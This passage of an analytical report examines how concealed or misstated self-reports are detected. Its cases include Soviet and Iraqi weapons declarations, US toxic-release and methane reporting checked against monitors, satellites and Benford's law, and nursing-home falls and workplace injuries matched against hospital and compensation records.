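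The programme came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. British and American officials pressed Moscow privately and visited several sites in 1991. In 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, banned further work and attributed the Sverdlovsk deaths to the military. In its declaration that year, Russia admitted to offensive work from the 1940s until March 1992.

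This declaration was exceptionally informative but incomplete. The American government has complained ever since that Russia has not shown whether it destroyed the old weapons materials or put them to peaceful use. The new question about past programmes gave Russia a chance to admit to its own, but getting an answer took a defector and a change of government.

### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union, had international inspectors on its territory while it concealed a weapons programme. A ministerial answer in the UK Parliament records that Iraq declared its civilian nuclear facilities, including the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a safeguards agreement of February 1972. Before 1991, the agency knew only the results of its twice-yearly inspections at Tuwaitha, according to Thome (1992), a former member of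 the agency's inspection team.

Israel bombed one of the reactors in June 1981. Inspectors kept visiting the declared buildings, but scientists from the programme later said the attack had led Iraq to switch to enriching uranium in secret at undeclared sites (NTI, *Iraq Nuclear Overview*).

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Iraq's first declaration, that April, was still selective. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim, but left out the enrichment sites at Tarmiya and Sharqat and the weapons development site at Al Atheer. Iraqi officials then obstructed inspectors at another undeclared site. In July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by several methods.

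Some of the secret work had taken place very close to the inspectors. The Washington Institute quotes Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA's team, on finding "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha" that safeguards inspectors had never entered. Yet the highly enriched fuel that Iraq had declared for its reactors appeared to be intact, so that part of its declaration had been accurate.

Checking what a government declares cannot establish that it has declared everything. If an inspector opens ten declared stores and finds every item in place, that result is equally likely whether or not there is an undeclared eleventh store, so as evidence about the eleventh it has a likelihood ratio of 1. A clean result can even mislead a reader who takes care over declared material as a sign of general good faith. The IAEA reached this conclusion itself and in the 1990s began a reform to look for undeclared activities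 as well as declared ones.

### How long the truth took

| Concealed activity | Started | Came out | Years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet illegal whaling | 1948 | 1993 | 45 | Change of government, preserved records |
| Soviet biological weapons work under the treaty | 1975 | 1992 | 17 | Defector, change of government |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | After June 1981 | 1991 | About 10 | Defeat in war, intrusive inspections |

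The count in the biological weapons row starts in the year the treaty took effect, but the yearly declarations had existed for only five years when Russia confessed. In each case outsiders had suspected the truth much earlier but could not force the government to open its files.

Such delays weaken the incentive to report truthfully. By 1993 the Soviet state no longer existed, its last commercial whaling had ended six years earlier, and many of the responsible officials had retired or died. A penalty that arrives after 45 years will not deter a minister who expects to be in office for five, even if discovery is certain.

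The true average delay is probably longer than the table suggests, because the table can include only falsehoods that have already been exposed. It would omit a deception that began in 1981 and is still secret, even though that deception would have lasted more than four times as long as Iraq's.

### The cases nobody has found

The same problem prevents anyone from using these cases to estimate how common falsification is. Suppose 100 governments send declarations and four have been caught lying. If every liar gets caught, only those four lied, but if one in ten does, about 40 lied. Nobody can tell from the four cases which is true, because the liars who weren't caught look the same as the honest governments.

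Exposed cases are also unlikely to be typical. Soviet managers needed true catch figures to pay bonuses and plan the next season, so the whaling industry kept records that later exposed its false returns. A government that never counts what it hides leaves much less for historians to find. Two of the three cases here come from the Soviet Union, whose collapse opened archives and freed people to talk.

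The evidence that Japan falsified its whaling statistics depends on which records people kept. Retired company staff and biologists had preserved true figures for some coastal stations, and from 1999 a Japanese scientist and a former station manager used them to document falsification there. No such records have appeared for Japan's factory fleets, and the case against them rests on comparison with the Soviet data, which would have been much weaker if Tormosov had burned his passports as the rules required.

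## Misstated quantities: pollution reports checked against measurements

A wrong figure in a pollution report can come from deceit, an arithmetic error or a poor estimate. The Soviet whaling ministry knew how many whales its fleets had killed and sent a different number abroad, but the manager of a chemical plant may not know how much solvent escaped from the pipes last year, because nobody measured it. There may be no secret true records for historians to find later, so somebody outside the plant has to measure the solvent to learn the real amount.

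### How the Toxics Release Inventory works

Many of these comparisons use the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database of yearly reports that American plants send to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people (Currie and Schmieder 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*). At first it covered only manufacturers. Under the general thresholds given in *Association between Six Environmental Chemicals and Lung Cancer Incidence*, a plant with ten or more full-time employees must report if, in a year, it makes or processes over 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses over 10,000 pounds in some other way. It files a separate form for each chemical, listing the amounts it released to air, water and land.

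The plant does not have to measure any of these amounts. According to EPA, plants often use measurements they already take for other reasons, and have to make "reasonable estimates" when they lack suitable data. Many plants rely on emission factors, which are average releases for an industrial process. If the factor is two pounds of solvent per car painted, a plant that paints 10,000 cars reports 20,000 pounds. A well-kept plant and one with leaking valves would report the same figure if they painted the same number of cars. In 2006 EPA's inspector general concluded that the factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries, according to ProPublica, an American news organisation that investigated the inventory in 2021.

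EPA staff check the forms from their desks. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists some of the warning signs they look for, such as a large change in releases, the same quantity for more than two years, or a plant that holds large amounts of volatile chemicals but reports little escaping into the air. They also compare the forms with what the plant reported to other EPA programmes. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal point, but they are unlikely to catch a plant that has always reported half its emissions, because its figures still rise and fall naturally.

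EPA has also occasionally surveyed reporting at the plants, but its *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes these surveys as voluntary and confidential, so a plant with something to hide could decline to take part.

Currie and Schmieder write that in the first five years of the programme, EPA carried out over 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for failing to report. At about 640 inspections a year among some 20,000 reporting plants, each plant could expect a visit about once in 30 years. The fine for not reporting could reach $27,500 per violation per day, but ProPublica found that EPA almost never penalises a plant for reporting a wrong amount. EPA would have to prove that an estimate was wrong when nobody had measured the true figure. Plants therefore have much more reason to file a report than to make it accurate.

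Missing reports may matter less than inaccurate ones. An enforcement programme in Minnesota looked for companies that had failed to report and found many, but they tended to be small polluters, and adding them hardly changed the totals (Brehm and Hamilton 1996, cited in Currie and Schmieder).

### Reported falls and monitor readings

Plants reported releases about 40% lower in 1999 than in 1988. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tested whether such reductions were real by comparing the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA's pollution monitors. The monitors did not always show reductions similar to the large ones the plants reported.

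A monitor cannot check a plant's figure directly, because the plant reports pounds per year and the monitor measures how much of a chemical is in the air at one spot, whatever its source. Percentage changes in the two are easier to compare, but even these should not be equal. Suppose a monitor reads 10 units of a chemical, 6 from local plants and 4 from traffic, and the plants then report a 60% cut. If the cut is real and traffic stays the same, the reading should fall to 6.4, a drop of only 36%. If it falls to 9, the plants' share has dropped from 6 units to 5, or by about 17%, and they have claimed more than three times the cut they made. An analyst who did not know the traffic's share could mistake a true report for a false one.

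Lower emissions from traffic can also make a false report look true. *Air Toxics Improvements in New Jersey since 1990*, from the state's environment department (NJDEP), presents an almost 77.5% fall in reported air emissions since 1988 alongside falling readings at a monitor in Camden. Benzene is one of the chemicals that fell there, but cars emit a lot of it, and cleaner petrol and engines would have lowered the reading even if no factory had changed anything.

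Other studies of the inventory also disagree. According to Currie and Schmieder, Natan and Miller (1998) audited plants with large changes and found that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions. This suggests that most of the fall was real, though some came from making less rather than polluting less per unit. Koehler and Spengler (2007) found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry. Both findings can be right, since an industry can under-report every year and still cut its emissions.

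Currie and Schmieder mainly studied health, but their work also tested the reports indirectly. They compared the releases that plants reported in each American county with the records of babies born there. When reported releases in a county rose, babies tended to be born earlier and weigh less. The association was much stronger for chemicals thought to harm development than for others. It was also stronger for leaks near the ground than for smoke from tall stacks, which travels further before it reaches people. Birth records are compiled independently of the inventory, so this pattern would be surprising if the reported amounts were arbitrary.

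The birth records are good evidence that the reports are informative, but they do not establish that the reports are accurate. If every plant had reported half of its releases, the same counties would still have had the worst years, and the harm per reported pound would have looked twice as large.

### Made-up numbers and first digits

When no monitor stands near a plant, an analyst can still look for signs of invention in the figures themselves. Invented figures tend to depart from Benford's law, which gives these expected shares for each first digit:

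| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

Steady growth illustrates the reason. A quantity growing by 10% a year takes about seven years to grow from 1,000 to 2,000, but about one year to grow from 9,000 to 10,000. Someone who looks at it in a random year is therefore much more likely to see a number that starts with 1 than one that starts with 9. The law works best for figures that range over several powers of ten, as releases from small workshops and giant smelters do.

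De Marchi and Hamilton used the monitors as a control. When higher first digits were steadily less common in the measured concentrations, from 1 to 9, they expected the same pattern in the reported emissions. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not follow it. They concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Plants can fail the digit test without lying. If many engineers round their estimates to 250 or 500 pounds, the digits 2 and 5 will come up too often. A failed test is also equally compatible with over-reporting and under-reporting, so when Currie and Schmieder describe the result for lead and nitric acid as under-reporting, that conclusion has to rest on the monitor readings.

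Passing the test is weaker evidence still, because the reported figures would fit the same pattern if every plant halved its true figure. Numbers that began with 2 or 3 would now begin with 1, and their combined share is 17.6% + 12.5% = 30.1%, the expected share for 1. Numbers that began with 4 or 5 would now begin with 2, and their combined share is 17.6%, the expected share for 2. The same holds for every other digit.

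*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* reached a more favourable conclusion than the 2006 study. In this work, Osiecki and colleagues (2024) tested the total releases of 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters, and found no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. On average, the observed share of each first digit differed from the expected share by 0.00345, or about a third of a percentage point. (The article gives the limit for close conformity as 0.0006, which would make this a failure. It is evidently a misprint for the usual 0.006.)

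Suppose 8% of the sites, more than 600, made up their totals and used all nine digits equally often. The average difference would be only about 0.005, which is within that limit, so the data would still pass the test.

Osiecki and colleagues also added up all the chemicals at each site, whereas de Marchi and Hamilton tested chemicals separately. If a plant releases 50,000 pounds of solvent and invents a figure of 40 pounds for lead, its total is 50,040 pounds, and the first digit would still be 5 if it had invented a different small figure. Pooling different kinds of data also tends to bring the digits closer to Benford's law, so the pooled data could easily pass the test even if the lead figures were as bad as before.

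Reports of lead emissions may have become more accurate after a 2001 EPA rule lowered the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to compare reports from before and after the rule, and found that the later ones were significantly more accurate by this measure. Over the same period, the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting apparently fell, while plants had to do more to reduce their emissions. The researchers call the improvement a puzzle because a firm that weighed only penalties against costs should have become less honest.

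They suggest that the rule made firms invest in the staff and systems needed to report properly, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. The first explanation makes sense if many of the earlier errors were honest. A firm that did not know how much lead it released could not report the amount accurately, whatever the penalty, until it had a system for tracking it.

Two cautions apply to this result. The lower threshold brought in many smaller users of lead, and this wider range of plants may fit Benford's law better even if those already reporting changed nothing. A firm that replaced rough guesses with a careful calculation that was always 30% too low would also look more accurate by this measure.

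### Errors that hurt the reporter

In 2016 a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, reported that it had released 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds into the air, up from 164 pounds the year before. For 2017 it reported 5,556 pounds, and the figure stayed near that level for two more years. Hexavalent chromium, one type of the metal, causes cancer, but the inventory's reporting form does not separate it from less dangerous types, so EPA assumed that it made up about a fifth of the total. On that assumption the factory, which had elementary schools downwind, was one of the worst sources of cancer-causing air pollution in the country.

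ProPublica's reporters found this in EPA's data. None of the 39 people they interviewed, including workers at the plant, had heard of such a rise. Boeing had told Oregon's regulators that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, and chrome plating shops had averaged about a pound a year in an older EPA survey. The state required Boeing to show its calculations, and from these the reporters worked out that in 2016 the company had begun counting all the chromium materials it bought, without subtracting most of what stayed on the aircraft or ended up in its filters. Boeing admitted the mistake and said it would correct its reports.

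Boeing had nothing to gain from falsely reporting that it was poisoning a suburb, so deceit is a very unlikely explanation. EPA had also noticed the figures. Its staff contacted the factory, which told them the data were accurate, and the agency apparently did not investigate further. Asking the factory to confirm its own figures could not reveal an error that the factory had not noticed.

The reporters then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 71% confirmed their figures and 29% noted errors. Some companies had put a number in the wrong place, and others had confused the amount of a chemical they bought with the amount they released. ProPublica points out that fear of bad publicity may have influenced some revisions, and that companies correct an overstatement far more readily than an understatement.

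The 29% rate does not apply to the whole inventory, because the reporters began with the plants whose reports looked worst. Suppose that 200 of 20,000 plants release 10,000 pounds each and the other 19,800 release 100 pounds each. Suppose also that one plant in 100 misplaces the decimal point by two places, and that its figure is equally likely to be 100 times too high or too low.

| Amount reported (pounds) | Plants reporting it | Of these, wrong |
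|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 297 | 99 |
| 100 | 19,603 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 |

A reader who investigates every plant that reports at least 10,000 pounds will find errors at 100 of 298 plants, about a third, although only 1% of all reports are wrong. All 100 errors will be overstatements. The most dangerous mistake in the table is that of the large plant that wrongly reported 100 pounds, the same amount that 19,602 small plants reported truthfully.

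*Environmental ranking of European industrial facilities by toxicity and global warming potentials* describes a similar error in European data. The European register of industrial emissions listed the Delimara power plant in Malta as releasing 693,000 kilograms of chromium to water in 2017, when the true figure was probably 693. The European Environment Agency spotted the error but generally cannot change such entries itself, so it asks member states to correct them, and some do not.

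Honest corrections to individual reports can make the total less accurate. ProPublica recounts The Intercept's finding that several plants edited their reports on ethylene oxide after EPA judged the gas to be 30 times more carcinogenic than it had thought. Some of the old figures may well have been too high, but a plant whose rough estimate is too low has no reason to look again. Suppose ten plants each release 100 pounds, and five estimate 150 while five estimate 50. Their reports add up to the true total of 1,000. If only the plants that overestimated correct their reports, the total falls to 750, a quarter below the true amount.

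### Methane from landfills and gas fields

Large American emitters of greenhouse gases report to a separate EPA scheme, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Instruments on aircraft and satellites can detect one of these gases, methane. In *High-resolution US methane emissions inferred from an inversion of 2019 TROPOMI satellite data*, Nesser, Jacob and colleagues (2024) checked individual landfills' methane reports against satellite measurements.

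Researchers started with a map of estimated methane emissions and used an atmospheric model to calculate the concentrations those emissions would produce. They then adjusted the map until the calculated concentrations matched satellite readings as closely as possible. For 70 landfills, the resulting emissions estimates were a median of 77% higher than the operators had reported for the same year.

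The researchers attribute the gap to leaks, site-specific changes that the reporting methods missed, and overly optimistic assumptions about how much gas the landfills capture. A small error about capture can greatly change the emissions figure. If a landfill produces 100 tonnes of methane and its operator assumes that the pipes collect 75, it reports 25. If the pipes really collect 56, 44 tonnes escape, 76% more than reported. These operators seem to have subtracted too much for capture, whereas Boeing had forgotten to subtract it at all. They may have followed the approved method in good faith, though they also had little reason to question a method that made their emissions look low.

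In a national inventory, a government estimates a whole country's emissions, partly from company reports and partly from averages for sources that do not report. Nesser and colleagues estimated methane from all landfills in the 48 contiguous states at 6.9 million tonnes (6.4 to 7.5 million across versions of their analysis), 51% above EPA's national inventory. The inventory draws on the operators' reports, so it can contain their errors, but a supervisor cannot tell from a gap in the national total which operator was wrong.

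In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) combined aerial surveys of six regions that accounted for 52% of US onshore oil production and 29% of gas production. They estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced there escaped (95% confidence interval 2.79% to 3.14%), roughly three times the estimate in the government's national inventory. Loss rates ranged from 0.75% to 9.63% across the regions, so a single correction factor for the whole industry would be badly wrong in most places.

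In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of all well-site emissions. An operator who multiplies the number of valves by an average leak per valve will miss a tank hatch left open. If the prescribed method is to count valves, an operator can follow it honestly and still report far too little. The surveys are therefore strong evidence that the official estimate was too low, but weak evidence that any particular company lied.

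The programme that collects the companies' figures may not last. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for nearly all of the categories it covers. Some oil and gas operations would stay in but would not have to report until 2034. EPA had not made a final decision by the autumn of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). On 14 October the agency postponed the reports for 2025 a second time, to 10 March 2027, three weeks before the reports for 2026 fall due. It said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its electronic reporting system was not ready. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October.

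More than 8,000 facilities are still legally required to report. Some businesses asked EPA to keep all or part of the programme, and Colorado has built its own forms so it does not have to wait for the federal system. If the federal reports stop, satellites can still find large methane plumes over a landfill, but in many states nobody will be able to compare them with the emissions the operator reported.

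### What an outside measurement has to match

An outside measurement can show that a report is wrong only if both refer to the same quantity, place and period. In Houston in 2008, public officials pointed to unhealthy levels of benzene at 13 air monitors, while a trade association pointed to a 12% fall in the county's reported benzene emissions between 2004 and 2006. Both could have been correct, because the officials were describing the level of benzene in the air from every source, while the association was describing a change in what plants said they had released.

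Researchers studying oil refineries came closer to a fair test. They used each company's reported emissions to calculate the expected benzene concentration at the refinery's fence, with the kind of computer model EPA uses. They then took the actual readings there and subtracted the benzene from traffic and neighbouring plants. The remainder was 28 times the calculated level at the Pasadena Refinery and 27 times at the Navajo Refinery, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

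These results were among the most extreme in the study. They are strong evidence that the companies' figures were too low, because errors in the model's weather data or source positions would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. But they do not mean that the refineries released 28 or 27 times what they reported, since a leak near the ground and close to the fence raises the reading there much more than the same amount of benzene from a tall chimney.

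The period covered is often the hardest thing to match between a report and a measurement. Suppose a gas compressor leaks a tonne of methane an hour for 5% of the year, or 438 tonnes. An aircraft that passes over once will most likely detect nothing. If it passes during a leak and someone multiplies the reading by the hours in a year, the estimate will be 8,760 tonnes, 20 times too high. Averaging such readings over hundreds of similar compressors would give roughly the right answer. A supervisor can therefore learn that an industry is under-reporting its emissions well before there is enough evidence against any one company.

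## Events left out: workplace injuries and nursing-home falls

A broken hip is easier to check than a year's solvent emissions because it is a single event with a date and a patient's name. In the year to June 2023, hospitals admitted residents of one large New York nursing home after 13 falls with major injuries. The home reported three of them. Those three reports may have been accurate, but ten falls were missing, and an investigator could identify each one.

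In this method, called matching, the investigator takes a list of events from an independent record, looks up each one in the regulated party's reports, and calculates the share that appears there. The result depends on which list the investigator starts from. In 2014 the federal agency that supervises nursing homes started from the homes' reports instead and compared them with medical records at 25 volunteer homes. In 26% of the reports it reviewed, the two documents differed on whether a fall had caused a major injury. But the home had written both documents, so the agency would have missed any fall left out of both.

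### Falls that nursing homes leave out

American nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients (the public insurance schemes for older, disabled and poor people) must assess every resident at least once a quarter, and again when a resident leaves for hospital. Each assessment includes the number of falls with major injury, such as a fracture, since the last one. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which supervises the homes, uses these reports to publish a fall rate for each home. Families can consult the rate when choosing a home, and the rate for long-stay residents also counts towards the home's star rating.

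A hospital that treats a nursing-home resident after a fall bills Medicare separately and has no reason to protect the home. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, matched hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 with the homes' assessments. They included only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the staff almost certainly knew about the injury. The homes had reported 57.5% of these 150,828 major-injury falls.

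A later, similar study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), covers 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023. The homes did not report 18,369 of them. The total share reported had barely changed in a decade, but the later sample contained many more short-stay residents, whose falls homes report less often. For long-stay residents, the share reported rose from 63% in the earlier study to 73%. Some of that rise may come from differences in method, since the two studies defined short stays differently and only the later one included people in private Medicare plans.

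Homes left out this many falls even though state inspectors visit them about once a year. The inspectors check the accuracy of assessments for only a sample of residents, as one task among many. A visit does little to verify a report unless the inspector compares the report with a separate record of events.

The share of falls left out varied widely in the 2025 study:

| Compared by | Lowest share left out | Highest share left out |
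|---|---|---|
| Place | South Dakota, 21% | Washington, DC, 64% |
| Location | Rural, 31% | Not rural, 48% |
| Owner | Government, 33% | For-profit company, 45% |
| Length of stay | Over 100 days, 27% | 100 days or fewer, 54% |
| Resident's age | 85 or over, 38% | Under 65, 55% |

In the earlier study, homes also reported a larger share of white residents' falls (59%) than of other residents' falls (46%). Part of this gap arose because homes with more Black, Hispanic or Asian residents reported less, but there was also a smaller gap within homes. Someone who used the official figures to look for unequal care would therefore underestimate it.

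### Concealment or poor paperwork

HHS OIG did not investigate why homes left falls out, and the evidence on motive is mixed. The same assessment form asks new residents about falls in the month before they arrived. Sanghavi and colleagues found that homes recorded 94.3% of those falls, even though staff had not witnessed them. This fits the suspicion that homes omit falls they might be blamed for. But residents who arrive soon after a hospital stay often bring paperwork describing the injury, which makes the question easy to answer.

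Homes report the falls of long-stay residents more fully than those of short-stay residents, even though only long-stay residents' falls count towards the star rating. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, because a manager who only wanted to protect the rating would do the opposite. Staff probably know the long-stay residents better and keep fuller notes on them.

In many omissions, the home reports a fall but leaves out the major injury. For white long-stay residents with a major injury, homes reported a fall of some kind in 82.8% of cases, but a fall with major injury in 64.5%. A nurse may complete the form before hearing the hospital's diagnosis, though homes have 14 days to complete it and can correct it afterwards. A home that wanted a better rating could also downgrade the injury on purpose, and the form would look the same.

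### Ratings built on the missing falls

If every home left out the same share of its falls, families could still use the published rates to compare homes. To test this, Sanghavi and colleagues sorted homes into five equal groups by the number of falls in 2014 hospital bills.

| Group of homes | Falls in hospital bills, per 100 residents | Published fall rate | Homes with 4 or 5 stars for quality |
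|---|---|---|---|
| Most falls | 6.0 | 4.1% | 75% |
| Second | 3.6 | 3.6% | 78% |
| Third | 2.6 | 3.3% | 81% |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 3.1% | 77% |
| Fewest falls | 1.1 | 2.7% | 82% |

The homes in the top group had more than five times as many falls recorded in hospital bills as those in the bottom group, but their published rate was only about one and a half times as high. Three-quarters of the top group had four or five stars for quality. Across individual homes, the correlation between the two fall rates was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

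Some of this disagreement would remain even if every home reported honestly. The published rate covers only long-stay residents and includes falls that did not lead to a hospital admission. And a home with 100 residents has so few serious falls a year that chance affects its ranking. Even so, a correlation of 0.22 is very low for two measures of nearly the same thing.

HHS OIG found that homes with published fall rates of 2% or less had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital bills, while homes with rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. It concluded that the low rates probably reflected missing reports more than safe care. But leaving out falls itself lowers a home's published rate, so homes that underreport would tend to have the lowest rates even if they were just as safe as other homes.

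Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, compared homes that reported under half of their long-stay residents' falls with homes that reported more than 80%. Hospital bills showed nearly the same frequency of serious falls in both groups, 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents. But the published rates were 2.6% for the low reporters and 3.7% for the high reporters, so a family that chose by published rate would have tended to pick a home that reported less. The low reporters also had better average ratings for quality, which rest largely on what homes report about themselves, but worse ratings for staffing and inspection results.

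Leaving out falls has little effect on a home's overall star rating, because falls are one of the 15 quality measures that go into it. Five-star homes left out 45% of their falls and one-star homes 43%. The New York home that reported three of its 13 falls had five stars.

Good reporting on one subject also doesn't guarantee good reporting on another. Sanghavi and Chen matched hospital bills for severe pressure ulcers in the same way and found that homes had reported 67.7% of the ulcers. In states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their ulcers.

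### Employers' injury logs

Most American employers with more than ten workers must keep a log of work injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers for the figures in these logs each year and estimates national injury rates from them. Injured workers can separately claim workers' compensation, which is insurance for medical costs and lost wages, and those claims provide a second list of injuries to match against employers' records.

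Studies comparing the two lists estimate that the employer survey misses 20% to 70% of cases (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017, *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness*). The range is wide partly because the studies cover different states and kinds of injury, and because the rules for the two lists differ. For example, an injury that keeps someone at home for one day belongs in the log, but many states pay lost wages only after several days.

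Boden and Ozonoff (2008) linked individual cases from an employer survey and workers' compensation systems in six states. According to *Analyzing Workers’ Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data*, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that led to time off work, and the compensation systems missed over 180,000. About 69,000 of these were in neither source. That leaves about 270,000 injuries recorded only by the compensation systems and about 110,000 recorded only by the survey. A researcher who treated the compensation claims as complete would therefore have underestimated the number of injuries.

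No record contains the 69,000, so researchers have to estimate such a figure from the overlap between the lists. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* does this with two Swedish registers. The first held 70,063 injuries, the second held 44,075, and 31,189 were in both. The first register therefore contained 71% of the injuries in the second. If it also contained 71% of all injuries, the total was about 99,000, and some 16,000 were in neither register. The paper's estimate of the number in neither, adjusted for workers' sex, age and country of birth, is 13,522.

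The method assumes that an injury's presence in one list does not make it more likely to be in the other. This is doubtful when the same employer influences both lists. If a manager who keeps an injury out of the log also discourages the worker from claiming insurance, the lists will overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate of missing injuries will be too low.

### Why injuries go missing from the log

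One cause is the definition of a recordable injury. OSHA requires employers to record an injury if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid or meets certain other criteria. Closing a cut with adhesive strips counts as first aid, but stitches count as medical treatment. Two clinics could treat similar cuts differently, and only one of the employers would have to record the injury. Legal definitions similarly affect which AI incidents a developer must report.

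The US Government Accountability Office (2009), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found several other causes in *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process*. Some people who kept the logs did not understand the rules. Employers feared higher insurance costs or losing contracts to competitors with lower injury rates. Workers feared punishment, or losing a reward that depended on a low injury count. A crew that gets a bonus for a month without injuries, for example, has a reason to persuade a colleague with a sprained wrist not to report it. More than a third of the health practitioners surveyed said they had been pressured to give injured workers too little treatment so that the injuries would stay off the log.

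When a worker doesn't report an injury, the employer may file an incomplete log in good faith. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 American studies of this problem in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, and describe the worker's report as the first step of the process. A heavier penalty for falsifying logs would not reduce this underreporting, and could increase it if managers responded by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.

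### Pilots who gain by reporting

American aviation encourages reports by protecting the people who file them from penalties. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

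The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent record of violations.

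The reports are useful for learning how things go wrong. A captain can explain that two flights had similar call signs, or that the minimum altitude was printed on a chart where the crew did not look for it. One such account may be enough to get a chart corrected, even if nobody knows how many other crews misread it. NASA does not verify each account, but a pilot has little to gain from inventing a defect in a chart.

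NASA itself warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. Reporting is mostly voluntary, several people may report the same event, and accidents go to a separate investigating body. The protection also affects which mistakes pilots report. Like a reduced fine for firms that confess, it appeals most to those who expect to be caught anyway, such as a pilot whom a controller saw at the wrong altitude. Stricter enforcement could therefore increase the number of reports even if pilots made no more mistakes.

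### More accidents or better reporting

The number of reports depends on two things that a supervisor usually cannot see:

reports = events × share of events reported

Suppose 100 injuries occur in one year, and a supervisor who doesn't know that total receives 40 injury reports. The next year, the supervisor receives 60. At least three explanations would fit the increase.

| | Injuries | Share reported | Reports |
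|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Second year, if work became more dangerous | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Second year, if only reporting improved | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Second year, if work became safer and reporting improved | 80 | 75% | 60 |

In the last row, a supervisor who punished the firm for its rising count would be punishing it for becoming safer and more honest. Small changes in reporting can also create false trends in real data. Sanghavi and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, a long-stay resident's fall was 4.4 percentage points more likely to appear in the home's reports in 2015 than in 2011. If the share of falls reported rose from 60% to 64.4%, the number of reported falls would grow by 7% even if residents fell no more often.

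Matching the firm's reports to hospital records in both years can separate the explanations. Suppose a hospital has records of 50 of the injuries each year, and the firm reported 20 of those in the first year and 30 in the second. The share reported rose from 40% to 60%. Dividing the firm's total reports, 40 in the first year and 60 in the second, by these shares gives 100 injuries in each year. This works only if the firm reports injuries that reach the hospital about as often as it reports other injuries, which is unlikely if the hospital treats only the worst.

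The share of reported injuries that are severe can also help a supervisor tell whether work has become more dangerous or reporting has improved. Suppose 10 of the 100 injuries in the first year were severe and the firm reports all severe injuries. If work becomes 50% more dangerous, the second year's 60 reports will include 15 severe injuries, a quarter of the total, as in the first year. If only reporting improves, they will include 10, or a sixth.

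Firms do not always report severe events. Nursing homes left out more than two in five falls that put someone in hospital, and even deaths can go uncounted. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* found that 246 people died of work injuries in Norway during the period it examined at the beginning of this century, 44% more than the labour inspectorate had registered. A supervisor therefore needs a count of severe events from a source other than firms' own reports.

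American nursing homes are about to produce a rising count of this kind. From January 2027, CMS will add hospital bills to its published measure of falls among long-stay residents. RTI International's *Long-Stay Nursing Home* (2025), the technical design for the change, keeps the falls with major injury that homes report. It adds falls that a home reported as less serious but a bill shows caused a major injury, and falls that appear only in the bills. A home will no longer lower its rate by leaving out a fall that a hospital billed to Medicare, though it could still omit one that needed no hospital treatment. The change matters more because Medicare payments to the homes will also begin to depend on the measure in 2027.

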